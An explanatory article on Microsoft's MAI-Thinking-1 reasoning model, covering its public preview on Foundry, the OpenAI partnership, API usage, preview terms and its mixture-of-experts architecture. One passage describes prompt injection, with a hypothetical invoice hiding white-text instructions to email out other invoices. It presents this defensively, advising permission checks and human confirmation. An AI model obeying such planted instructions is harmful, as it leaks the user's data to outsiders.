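# MAI-Thinking-1: Microsoft's reasoning model and its public preview on Microsoft Foundry

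## What Microsoft released, and why it builds its own models

On 12 August 2026, Microsoft moved MAI-Thinking-1 from private to public preview on Microsoft Foundry, its cloud service for finding, testing and running AI models. The change opened the model to all Foundry customers, not only those Microsoft had approved, though Microsoft has not yet declared it generally available. MAI-Thinking-1 is the first reasoning model Microsoft has trained from scratch. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

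Microsoft AI (MAI), the division that built the model, had announced it ten weeks earlier, on 2 June, at Microsoft's developer conference, Build. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the division, presented it as "our first reasoning model" and one of a family of seven new models, according to the keynote transcript in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reported the private preview the same day, and Microsoft AI's original announcement, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, said a public preview would follow "soon". The current version of that page, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), includes the update of 12 August. The model's entry in the Foundry catalogue, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), still has the version number 2026-06-01, which suggests that the public got the June model and not a retrained one. The division released seven more models on 17 November,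 but the menu above Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) still lists MAI-Thinking-1 as the reasoning model, so none of them replaced it.

MAI-Thinking-1 is a medium-sized, mid-priced model that Microsoft intends for mathematics, programming and business work. In his keynote, Suleyman named reasoning and software engineering as the target uses. Microsoft's catalogue entry also lists financial modelling, statistical analysis, market sizing and forecasting. In the Microsoft AI announcement, the company argues that a model's size affects how often a business can afford to use it, so a medium-sized model can be used for daily work and not only for exceptional tasks. Microsoft compares the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic, which is its supplier and competitor, and reports that it matches Opus on one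 coding benchmark. Opus 4.6 came out in February, six months before the public preview opened.

### How a reasoning model works

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its parameters are the learned numbers that determine those probabilities. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 35 billion for any one token. Its context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is 256,000 tokens, which Microsoft equates to a 600-page document.

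Developers set the parameters in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token in a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. At this point the model can continue a text convincingly but is unreliable at following instructions or solving problems. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because the grader can check a final answer or run a program against its tests.

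A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it produces between the question and the answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so it can work through a long calculation in stages. But each token also takes computing time, so long chains of thought before simple replies make a model expensive to run. Microsoft therefore shortened the chains of thought it used in training, and it says the model puts more effort into harder prompts.

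Developers can build a capable model more cheaply through distillation, which means training it on another model's outputs. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Microsoft's earlier Phi models learned this way from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that its MAI-DS-R1 was a further-trained version of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Suleyman calls MAI-Thinking-1 Microsoft's "first reasoning model", but it is more precisely the first that isn't derived from another developer's model. His claim of "zero distillation" likewise holds only for other developers' models, because Microsoft used distillation to merge three specialist models of its own into MAI-Thinking-1.

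Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* (2026) gives the usual argument against distillation, that a student model can at best match its teacher. Microsoft AI's announcement makes a somewhat different argument, that a model that imitates another stays tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. Suleyman added a commercial reason at Build, saying that business customers want to know where a model's training data came from.

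### A seller of other companies' models

Microsoft's reasons for building its own models are not obvious, because it already sells the alternatives through Foundry. Dotson (2026) describes Foundry as a platform on which organisations test and deploy AI applications and agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. On the 29 July earnings call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Foundry had more than 11,000 models and 100,000 customers (Microsoft, 2026, transcript). The catalogue includes the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 17 November, the day Microsoft AI released its own seven models, Foundry also began general sales of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (Microsoft, 2026, Foundry blog). Microsoft makes money whichever model customers pick, because it rents out the computers on which they run all of them. It also owns a large stake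 in OpenAI and has a smaller investment in Anthropic.

This position depended too heavily on one supplier. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026) and later built Copilot, the AI assistant in its office and programming software, on OpenAI's models. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that its contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks, and capped the computing power it could use to train any one model. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them.

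TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the ban more narrowly, as a ban on developing AGI with OpenAI's research. It adds that OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, after which Microsoft risked losing access to later models. Under either description of the ban, Microsoft depended on a partner that could cut off its access to future models, and it had little freedom to prepare a substitute.

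Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract on 28 October 2025. Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2025), Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and an independent panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI has arrived. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run to 2032 and include models made after AGI is declared. Microsoft kept a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The contract still limits computing power, but only for models that Microsoft develops towards AGI using OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft does not mention this limit when it explains why it avoids distillation, but the limit would presumably not apply to a model built without OpenAI's intellectual property.

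A second amendment followed on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that day that its licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Amazon had already planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and after April Amazon's cloud could offer the OpenAI models that had once set Azure apart.

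Microsoft probably turned towards building its own models before the April deal, which some accounts, including *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, treat as the turning point. It announced MAI-Thinking-1 only five weeks after the deal but had been free to build such a model since October. In November, Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that his division had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year. Microsoft still planned to use OpenAI's models. Two days after the April deal, Nadella said that the company would "fully exploit" its access to them, as eWEEK's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will ‘Exploit’ Its New OpenAI Deal* (2026) reported.

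### The Superintelligence team and its slogan

On 6 November 2025, nine days after the October agreement, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which later built MAI-Thinking-1. He and Karén Simonyan, who became the team's chief scientist, had come to Microsoft in March 2024 from Inflection, an AI start-up Suleyman had founded. Other core researchers in the division joined the team with Simonyan, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), and Microsoft had hired more from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman expected it to take several years to get the company fully onto this path.

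The team's stated aim is "humanist superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance at every kind of task. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, proposes something more limited: very advanced systems that serve people, lean towards particular domains such as medicine, and have restricted autonomy. He concedes in the essay that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could keep control of a system that keeps getting smarter than they are. He described acceleration at all costs as a "crazy suicide mission" to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. Goldman and Kahn called the vocabulary "better marketing than science" for now.

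MAI-Thinking-1 doesn't fit the slogan well as Suleyman first explained it. His main example in November was a system for medical diagnosis, while MAI-Thinking-1 is a general text model. The June announcement presents a narrower, more practical version of the idea, in which models must remain subordinate to human control and must not refuse legitimate requests in the name of safety, because such refusals serve no one. In September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026).

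### The cost of running Copilot

Microsoft's more immediate motive is money. Companies have mostly paid a fixed fee per employee for Copilot, while Microsoft's computing costs grow with every request those employees make. On the July earnings call, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said heavier use of Copilot had slightly lowered the gross margin of the segment that includes Office. Growing use of GitHub Copilot, the version for programmers, had also put pressure on the cloud segment's margin, which a switch to usage-based billing in June eased somewhat.

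Earlier that month Bloomberg had reported, citing a person familiar with the company's AI strategy, that Microsoft was increasingly worried about the cost of top models from OpenAI and Anthropic and was shifting work to its own. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) repeated the story under a headline that overstated it. The in-house models were handling tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, which The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* rightly calls a small fraction of the total. Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, so this was fewer than one request a week for every 300 seats.

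Nadella has confirmed the direction himself, though. In a blog post of 23 July, covered in ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*, he set out plans to use the MAI models more widely and offer customers cheaper AI. On the earnings call six days later, he said a Microsoft voice model had cut the cost of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, by 89 percent in the business software Dynamics 365, and an image model had cut it by up to 84 percent in PowerPoint. Both are specialised models doing specific jobs. In his prepared remarks, he mentioned MAI-Thinking-1 only as one of the year's new releases and gave no savings figure for it.

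Nadella also argued that Microsoft needs to be resilient. The company now keeps what he calls the harness, the software that holds an assistant's memory, context and tools, separate from the model, so that "every model is substitutable". He cited the recent security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason to have several models, since one may be needed to repair what another has broken or to do what another refuses to do. Microsoft had begun to diversify well before this, letting some Copilot users choose Anthropic's models in September 2025, as Silicon Canals notes. The Next Web (2026) describes the result as a three-way hedge between the OpenAI stake, Anthropic's Claude and the MAI line. Nadella had reportedly feared that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" if it relied too heavily on one partner.

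Swapping models matters more when software chooses the model. By October, 90 percent of Copilot queries went through an automatic mode that picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. An in-house model that is good enough and cheaper can therefore take over work without any customer asking. The 90 percent figure doesn't show how many of those queries reach an MAI model.

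## How customers get access and what the preview allows

Before August, a company that wanted to use MAI-Thinking-1 had to submit an interest form and wait for approval, as Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* describes. Now any customer with an Azure account can set the model up without approval. Microsoft runs the model on its own computers, and customers send text to it over the internet rather than receiving a copy.

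### From the catalogue to a first answer

A customer starts by creating a Foundry resource, the account that holds its keys, permissions and bills. It then opens the model's entry in the catalogue and creates a deployment, a named access point that its programs use to reach the model. The customer picks the model version, a deployment type (which affects where Microsoft processes the data) and a capacity, which limits how many tokens the programs can use per minute. Developers can also create the deployment from a command line. Microsoft's documentation gives an example command for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a setting for each of these choices.

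Foundry then supplies an endpoint, which is the web address that receives requests, and a key that identifies the customer. Requests use Chat Completions, a format that OpenAI designed and many other companies adopted. For sample code, Microsoft's model card refers developers to the general Azure documentation. The request below follows the general format, for an imaginary company's bookkeeping assistant:

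```json
{
  "model": "MAI-Thinking-1",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "developer",
     "content": "Answer in one sentence. Use only figures from the tool."},
    {"role": "user",
     "content": "What did we spend on freight in May 2026?"}
  ],
  "tools": [
    {"type": "function",
     "function": {
       "name": "get_spending",
       "description": "Total spending for one category in one month",
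       "parameters": {
         "type": "object",
         "properties": {
           "category": {"type": "string"},
           "month": {"type": "string"}
         },
         "required": ["category", "month"]
       }
     }}
  ],
  "max_completion_tokens": 8000
}
```

The `model` field holds the name of the deployment. Here it matches the identifier in *MAI-Thinking-1 on Microsoft Foundry*, a third-party listing, but a customer can choose a different name. The `messages` field holds the conversation so far. In this format, the program resends the earlier messages with every new question, so a long conversation gradually fills the context window.

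The `developer` message contains instructions that the company writes and its users normally don't see. The `user` message contains what the person typed. The developer's instructions take priority when the two conflict, according to the feature list in *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*. Microsoft AI trained the model to follow several layers of instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that it will always put the developer's first. Leaving salary data out of the request is therefore safer than including it and instructing the model never to reveal it.

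The `tools` field is for function calling. It gives the model the name and purpose of a function in the company's own software, and the values the function needs. The model can't run the function itself, so it replies with the function's name and suggested values, in this case "freight" and "May 2026". The company's program then looks up the figure, adds it to the conversation as a new message and sends everything back, and the model writes its sentence. One user question can therefore take two or more requests.

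The last field, `max_completion_tokens`, caps the length of the reply. Older programs use `max_tokens` instead, and `system` in place of `developer`, so it is worth testing which names the endpoint accepts. The reply has a structure similar to the request's and contains the text or function call, a count of the tokens used, and a `finish_reason`, which shows whether the answer is complete or hit the cap.

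It is less clear how much control customers have over the model's reasoning. In the catalogue, Microsoft describes the chain of thought as internal and says the model adjusts its effort to the difficulty of the prompt. On its product page, however, Microsoft promises that customers can choose between a fast pass and an exhaustive one, and can inspect the reasoning in both cases. OpenAI's reasoning models on Foundry have a `reasoning_effort` setting for controlling effort. The basic Chat Completions format has no standard field for displaying the reasoning, so a developer who needs to see it would need to check what the endpoint returns.

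Microsoft advertises its choice of the Chat Completions format as making migration easy, and this is largely true for programs that already use it. The developer changes the address, the key and the model name, then tests whether the old instructions still work. But OpenAI now has a newer format, Responses, and Microsoft's documentation lists some OpenAI models, such as GPT-5.1-Codex, that accept only Responses. The catalogue entry for MAI-Thinking-1 mentions only Chat Completions, so a company that built its software around Responses would probably have to rewrite the code that calls the model.

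### Limits on a single request

MAI-Thinking-1 accepts and produces only text, so a program must first convert any photographs, recordings or scanned pages to text. The model has no built-in web search, and Microsoft gives its training cut-off as July 2025. A program must supply any more recent information in the prompt or through a function.

MAI-Thinking-1 has a context window of 256K tokens. Microsoft gives this figure in the June model card, the updated announcement and the catalogue entry, which describes the service that customers buy. Two other sources give smaller figures. *Microsoft AI Launches Seven New MAI Models* (2026), a short June summary of the launch, put the window at 128K, and a page on Microsoft's Foundry Labs site put it at 200K. Microsoft probably wrote the Labs page from older figures, because the page also lists a lower score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition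 used as a benchmark, than the current announcement does (95.9 percent against 97.0).

The maximum output is 64,000 tokens per reply. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* gives 256,000 for both input and output, but the article dates from the private preview, and the catalogue's limit applies to Foundry customers. If chain-of-thought tokens count towards the limit, as they do with OpenAI's reasoning models, a hard problem could use up much of the allowance before the answer begins. In that case, a developer who sets a lower cap, such as the 8,000 tokens in the example above, may pay for a long chain of thought and get an incomplete answer.

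Input and output also share the context window, so a customer who wants the full 64,000 tokens of output has about 192,000 left for input, including instructions, function descriptions and earlier messages. That is about 450 pages by Microsoft's measure, under which a 600-page document would fill the whole window and leave no room for a question or an answer.

### What "Preview" means for a customer

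Microsoft's catalogue entry describes MAI-Thinking-1 as ready for enterprise deployments but lists its lifecycle stage as "Preview". The company's documentation on Foundry models advises against using preview models in production, meaning software that a business or its customers depend on. Microsoft also reserves the right to upgrade every deployment of a preview model to a later preview or to the stable version. Microsoft wrote this caution for OpenAI's models, but it is the closest guide to how the company treats a preview on Foundry.

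The automatic upgrade is probably the most awkward of these terms. A company might test the current version, 2026-06-01, on a thousand of its own invoices and be satisfied with the error rate. If Microsoft then upgrades the deployment, the company's program keeps working, but the test results no longer describe the model it uses. The company needs to keep the test invoices and rerun the test after each upgrade. Preview models also fall outside the standard lifecycle for OpenAI's models on Azure, so customers can't count on the usual timetable for replacement and retirement.

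Customers probably also have no guarantee of availability during the preview. Azure's service-level agreements promise a minimum level of availability and give customers credit when Microsoft misses it. Microsoft's documentation says these agreements cover the models it sells directly, and MAI-Thinking-1 is one of them. However, Microsoft's general terms for Azure previews normally exclude previews from service-level agreements and offer them "as is".

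Microsoft can also withdraw a model. It retired the Foundry endpoint of MAI-DS-R1, its DeepSeek-based model, on 27 February 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. Users could keep running that model because Microsoft had published its parameters under an open licence, and they are still available to download. Customers of MAI-Thinking-1 have no such fallback and would have to switch to another model if Microsoft closed the endpoint, which is a good reason to keep the rest of their software independent of this one.

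MAI-Thinking-1 had not reached general availability by late November. Microsoft AI's announcement still described it as a public preview in mid-November, shortly before Microsoft's Ignite conference, where the company often moves products out of preview. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) summarised the changes on 24 November. It lists another Microsoft model, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, as newly generally available and several newer MAI models as entering preview, but doesn't include MAI-Thinking-1 in either group.

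### Where Microsoft processes the data

Microsoft's documentation on regions describes three geographical options for Foundry deployments. With a Global deployment, Microsoft may process prompts and replies in any Azure region where it has deployed the model. A Data Zone deployment keeps processing within either the United States or the European Union, and a Regional deployment keeps it in the single region the customer selected. In all three cases, stored data stays in the customer's chosen geography, such as Europe or Asia Pacific.

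MAI-Thinking-1 seems to be available only as a Global deployment. Microsoft's price table has one row for the model, "MAI-Thinking-1 Global", but both a global and a regional row for the older MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft promised on its June product page to bring the model to Foundry "across multiple regions". A Global deployment arguably fulfils that promise, but customers can't choose the region.

This makes no difference to many companies, but it could rule the model out for a German hospital or a bank whose regulator wants processing to stay in the EU, since Microsoft might process their prompts in the United States. Keeping stored data in Europe wouldn't help, because the prompt itself may contain a patient's details. Such customers have alternatives on the same platform, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Microsoft offered as a Data Zone deployment in the EU by June.

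Deployments also differ in how customers pay for capacity. Standard deployments charge by the token, provisioned deployments reserve computing power in advance, and batch deployments handle requests that can wait. MAI-Thinking-1 is available by the token, and in October it cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. The catalogue entry also mentions reserved capacity, but in a standard passage about all the models Microsoft sells directly. The same passage appeared in the June model card, when the model was still in private preview, so it is weak evidence that customers can reserve capacity for MAI-Thinking-1.

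### Uses that Microsoft rules out

The catalogue entry lists uses that Microsoft did not design or test the model for. Customers should not use the model as the sole basis for decisions that have legal, financial, medical or safety-critical consequences or that affect someone's employment, education, housing or credit. They also should not use it as a substitute for professional advice in regulated fields. Microsoft also prohibits applications meant to deceive, surveil or manipulate people.

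The word "sole" means that a bank may use the model to summarise a loan application for an employee who then decides, but should not let the model reject the applicant. The wording doesn't settle cases in between, such as an employee who approves two hundred of the model's recommendations an hour. Microsoft also promotes the model for financial modelling and forecasting, and its product page carries the logos of Mayo Clinic and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, but doesn't explain how either uses it. Microsoft is therefore marketing the model to businesses that the exclusions will affect, though this doesn't contradict the exclusions.

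Microsoft has also not systematically tested the model outside a set of listed languages, and it treats all others as out of scope. The catalogue entry refers to a section 2.5 for the list, but the June model card has no information in its language field. A company whose customers speak Finnish or Vietnamese, for example, should find the list before it builds anything, and run its own tests if the language is missing.

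Microsoft has not evaluated MAI-Thinking-1 for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted external content without human oversight or controls in the surrounding software. This is the exclusion most likely to affect developers. Untrusted content is any text that an outsider could have written, including web pages, incoming emails and public code. It exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in the text and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line in white type asking for a copy of all other invoices. If a bookkeeping assistant that reads the invoice can also send email, the model may try to send the copies.

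This matters because coding agents are one of the model's main advertised uses, and they routinely read other people's code. Microsoft doesn't exclude that use, but it expects a person or software to check the model's requests before they run.

In the catalogue entry, Microsoft states that MAI-Thinking-1 has "no native tool interface" and that the integrator, the company that builds the model into its own application, is responsible for the security boundary around any capability it connects. This is compatible with the advertised function calling because the model writes a request for a function, and only the integrator's program can carry it out. Any check therefore belongs in that program.

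In the bookkeeping example, the program should confirm that the person asking may see freight spending before it runs `get_spending`, whatever values the model has suggested. It should give the model only the functions the task needs. For actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or outgoing email, it can ask a person to confirm. These are ordinary precautions for any model with access to tools, and Microsoft reasonably leaves them to customers, since only customers can take them. Foundry therefore does not make an agent safe by default.

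### Other ways to reach the model

In June, Microsoft AI promised a public preview on MAI Playground, its own site for trying out models, and offered only the private preview on Foundry. In August the public preview opened on Foundry instead, and the updated announcement just ends with an invitation to "Try in Playground". By November the menu on Microsoft AI's website linked to MAI Labs but not to a playground, so Labs may be the Playground under a new name.

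MAI Labs is the easiest way to try the model. Visitors to the product page can type a question into a chat box, with no deployment or programming. Microsoft calls Labs a limited preview of experimental models and restricts it to personal, non-commercial use. It forbids using Labs, or anything the models write there, for school or work. The restriction is strange because the sample prompts next to the chat box include a 42-page infrastructure brief and a customer's refund request. Read strictly, it prevents employees from testing the model there on a work task, even before their company decides whether to pay for it on Foundry.

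The third route is hosting by other companies. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reported plans to offer MAI-Thinking-1 through Fireworks AI and Baseten, which run models for customers on rented computers, and through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many such hosts. This would help developers who don't want an Azure account, and a host with servers in one country might solve the data-location problem. But in November neither Microsoft AI's announcement nor its product page mentioned any of the three, so these plans have probably not gone ahead yet. Brady lists Baseten among the previews announced at Ignite, but that preview makes Baseten available to Microsoft's customers through Foundry. It isn't evidence that Baseten hosts MAI-Thinking-1. Foundry is still the only route that Microsoft has confirmed.

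## How the network is built and why it is cheap to run

MAI-Thinking-1 is cheap to run for its size because most of its trillion parameters are unused for any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts (MoE), parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks (experts), and each token passes through only a few of them. Microsoft chose this design for MAI-Base-1, the pre-trained model from which it made MAI-Thinking-1.

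According to Microsoft's technical report, MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion parameters and uses 34.7 billion of them (3.6 percent) for each token. Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 70 billion operations. A dense model of the same size, which would use every parameter for every token, would need about 28 times as many.

### One token's path through the network

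A token enters the network as a number, its position in a vocabulary of 200,019 entries. Microsoft chose OpenAI's vocabulary because it worked with the tools Microsoft already had, although Microsoft's own vocabularies had done slightly better in some tests. A lookup table converts the token's number into a list of 6,656 numbers, which represents the token from then on.

The list passes through 78 layers, each with two parts. The first is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" can mean something different after "river" than after "savings". The second is a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each part adds its result to the list instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed.

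The feed-forward blocks alternate between two kinds. In 39 layers the block is dense, and every token uses all of its 133 million parameters. In the other 39 it is an MoE block with 512 experts of 47 million parameters each, which works as follows:

1. A router, which is a small grid of learned numbers, computes a score for each of the 512 experts from the token's full list and selects the eight highest.
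2. A matrix that all the experts share compresses the list from 6,656 numbers to 3,072.
3. The system sends the compressed list to the chips that hold the eight selected experts.
4. Each expert processes its copy and returns a result of the same length.
5. The block adds up the eight results, weighted by the router's scores, and a second shared matrix expands the sum to 6,656 numbers.

After the last layer, the network compares the list with each entry in the lookup table and turns the 200,019 resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. Any division of labour among them comes from training the router and the experts together.

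Multiplying out the published dimensions shows where the parameters are. The figures are in billions, rounded.

| Part of the network | All parameters | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 942.2 | 14.7 |
| Attention | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Dense blocks | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Routers and compression | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Lookup table | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 962.1 | 34.7 |

The experts hold 98 percent of the parameters but account for less than half of the computation on any one token. This design saves computation but not memory. All the experts must stay loaded because the next token may need any of them, and at one byte per parameter they take up most of the model's 962 GB. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) lists 216 GB of memory for the company's own AI chip, so it would take five such chips just to hold the parameters.

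An MoE model also runs badly if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold those experts become a bottleneck while the others sit idle. Microsoft therefore adds a penalty for uneven routing during training. It found that counting tokens across the whole training batch, rather than within small parts of it, mattered much more than the exact formula for the penalty. In early versions, each expert had a maximum load, and the system dropped any tokens above it. From the third version on, every token reaches all the experts the router selects.

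One cause of uneven routing was attention's random starting values. With these values, attention at first does little more than average the tokens together, which makes them so similar that the router sends them to the same experts. In Microsoft's illustration, the busiest expert received almost four times the average load. Starting with attention's output at zero reduced this to about 1.6 times, and the model also learned better.

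### Why the network compresses tokens before sending them

The compression in steps 2 and 5 is a recent idea called LatentMoE. In *LatentMoE*, a paper from the chip-maker NVIDIA, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an MoE model is often limited by loading parameters from memory or moving tokens between chips, depending on how busy the service is, rather than by arithmetic.

When few tokens are in progress, loading an expert from memory takes longer than computing with it. NVIDIA's GB200 can do about 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so many tokens must use an expert before computing takes as long as loading. For Qwen3-235B, an open MoE model from Alibaba, Elango and colleagues calculate this threshold at about 1,418 tokens per expert, while services that have to answer quickly typically have a few hundred.

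The same formula gives a threshold of about 930 tokens for each of MAI-Base-1's experts. An average expert receives one token in 64, so Microsoft would need to process roughly 59,000 tokens at once to keep the arithmetic units busy. Each conversation contributes many tokens at once while the model reads a prompt, but only one at a time while it writes. This rough estimate suggests that the model is cheap per token on a large shared service, but considerably less cheap for a single company with light traffic on its own chips.

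When many tokens are being processed at once, traffic between chips becomes the bottleneck. In the Qwen example, sending tokens to the experts and back takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. Shorter lists help with both problems. In MAI-Base-1, the compression cuts the traffic for each token by 54 percent and shrinks every expert's matrices by the same proportion.

Elango and colleagues recommend using the savings to add more experts, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. Microsoft did much the same, adopting LatentMoE in the same revision that took the model from 4 active experts out of 192 to 8 out of 512. The router still works from the full list, which preserves the quality of its choices, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's training software.

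Compression can also discard information the experts need, and quality collapses if the compressed vectors are too short. There is good evidence that moderate compression is safe, but it comes from smaller models. NVIDIA tested models with up to 95 billion parameters, a tenth the size of MAI-Base-1, and found that LatentMoE did better than a standard MoE using the same amount of compute.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent found the same in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, using models of 3.4 and 8 billion parameters. Halving the list and doubling the number of experts raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 50.2 to 51.4 percent in the smaller model and from 54.9 to 56.0 percent in the larger one. Fourfold compression gave slightly smaller gains. Microsoft compresses the list by a factor of 2.2, which is close to halving it.

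Wang and colleagues also found that experts work best when the list they receive is about as long as the one they use internally, with little loss if the ratio is between 0.6 and 1.4. In MAI-Base-1 the two lengths are 3,072 and 5,120, a ratio of 0.6, which is at the bottom of that range. Microsoft first planned to use 3,328 instead of 3,072, which would have been nearer the middle, but the software that moves tokens between chips requires a multiple of 512.

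### Attention and the memory it needs

Attention also requires computation and memory that grow with the length of the text. For every token, each attention layer stores a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then mixes in their values. Storing these keys and values in what is called the KV cache means the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token, but the cache occupies memory until the reply is finished.

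MAI-Base-1 limits this computation by restricting most layers to recent text. It has 65 local layers, in which a token can draw on only the most recent 512 tokens, and 13 global layers, in which a token can draw on the entire text. A global layer follows every five local layers, so the last layer is global. A fact on page 3 of a contract can still influence an answer written after page 400, but only through a global layer.

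The saving is easy to calculate. Each layer stores keys and values for 8 heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), with 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per layer.

With the full context of 262,144 tokens, the memory needed is:

- 13 global layers: 13 × 262,144 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 14.0 GB
- 65 local layers: 65 × 512 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 0.1 GB
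- 78 global layers, for comparison: 78 × 262,144 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 84 GB

So one full context takes about 14 GB instead of 84 GB. If the parameters took up no space, a chip with 216 GB of memory could serve 15 such conversations at once instead of two. The saving is zero for texts shorter than 512 tokens and approaches sixfold as texts get longer. Microsoft used 2-byte numbers when it ran the model during reinforcement learning, but the public service may use smaller ones, which would reduce both memory totals by the same proportion.

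Sharing keys and values saves even more memory. Each layer compares tokens in 80 ways, and each group of ten comparisons shares one set of keys and values, so the cache is a tenth of the size it would be if every comparison had its own. These savings are especially important for a reasoning model because its chains of thought are long. Microsoft reports that the KV cache was the main bottleneck when the model worked on single questions in reinforcement learning, where an answer could be up to 128,000 tokens long.

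Microsoft took the five-to-one pattern from Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Inkling, another large model, uses the same ratio and the same 512-token window, according to *inkling architecture benchmark notes*. But developers disagree about whether the saving has drawbacks. *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes how the Chinese company MiniMax tried mixing local and global layers in its M2 model, then went back to global attention in every layer.

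Microsoft tested whether a model, apparently one smaller than MAI-Base-1, can use distant information. It inserted increasing amounts of irrelevant text between two related 16,000-token passages, up to a total of 256,000 tokens. After training on long documents, the model predicted the second passage almost equally well at every distance. Microsoft compared it with a version that lacked that training, not with one that had only global layers, so the test doesn't show whether the five-to-one pattern reduces quality.

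### How Microsoft tested the design

Testing every idea on a trillion-parameter model would be far too expensive, and results from small models can be misleading because many improvements fade as models grow. Microsoft therefore uses a scaling ladder, a series of eight models with the same proportions, from 12 layers and 365 million active parameters to 78 layers and 35.6 billion. The number of layers determines almost everything else. For instance, the length of a token's list is the number of layers times 256/3, or 6,656 for 78 layers. To test a change, Microsoft trains models on several rungs and checks whether the benefit lasts as the models get larger.

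Microsoft measures the benefit by the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the actual next tokens in text it was not trained on. Microsoft averages the loss over nearly 40 private tests. Programming counts for half of the total, and science and mathematics for another 35 percent, so the design is tuned to those subjects.

Microsoft first fits a curve to the results of the existing design, the baseline:

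L = A·C^(−α) + E

L is the loss and C is the cost of training. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, A sets the size of the rest, and α determines how quickly the rest shrinks as spending grows. Suppose a new design reaches a loss of L′ at a cost of C′. Solving the equation for C gives the cost at which the baseline would reach the same loss, f⁻¹(L′) = (A/(L′ − E))^(1/α). The efficiency gain (EG) is the ratio of the two costs:

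EG = f⁻¹(L′)/C′

An EG of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30 percent more training to match the new design. The measure makes small differences in loss easier to judge. For example, if α were 0.1, a design that reduced the removable part of the loss by 1 percent with the same amount of training would have an EG of about 1.11.

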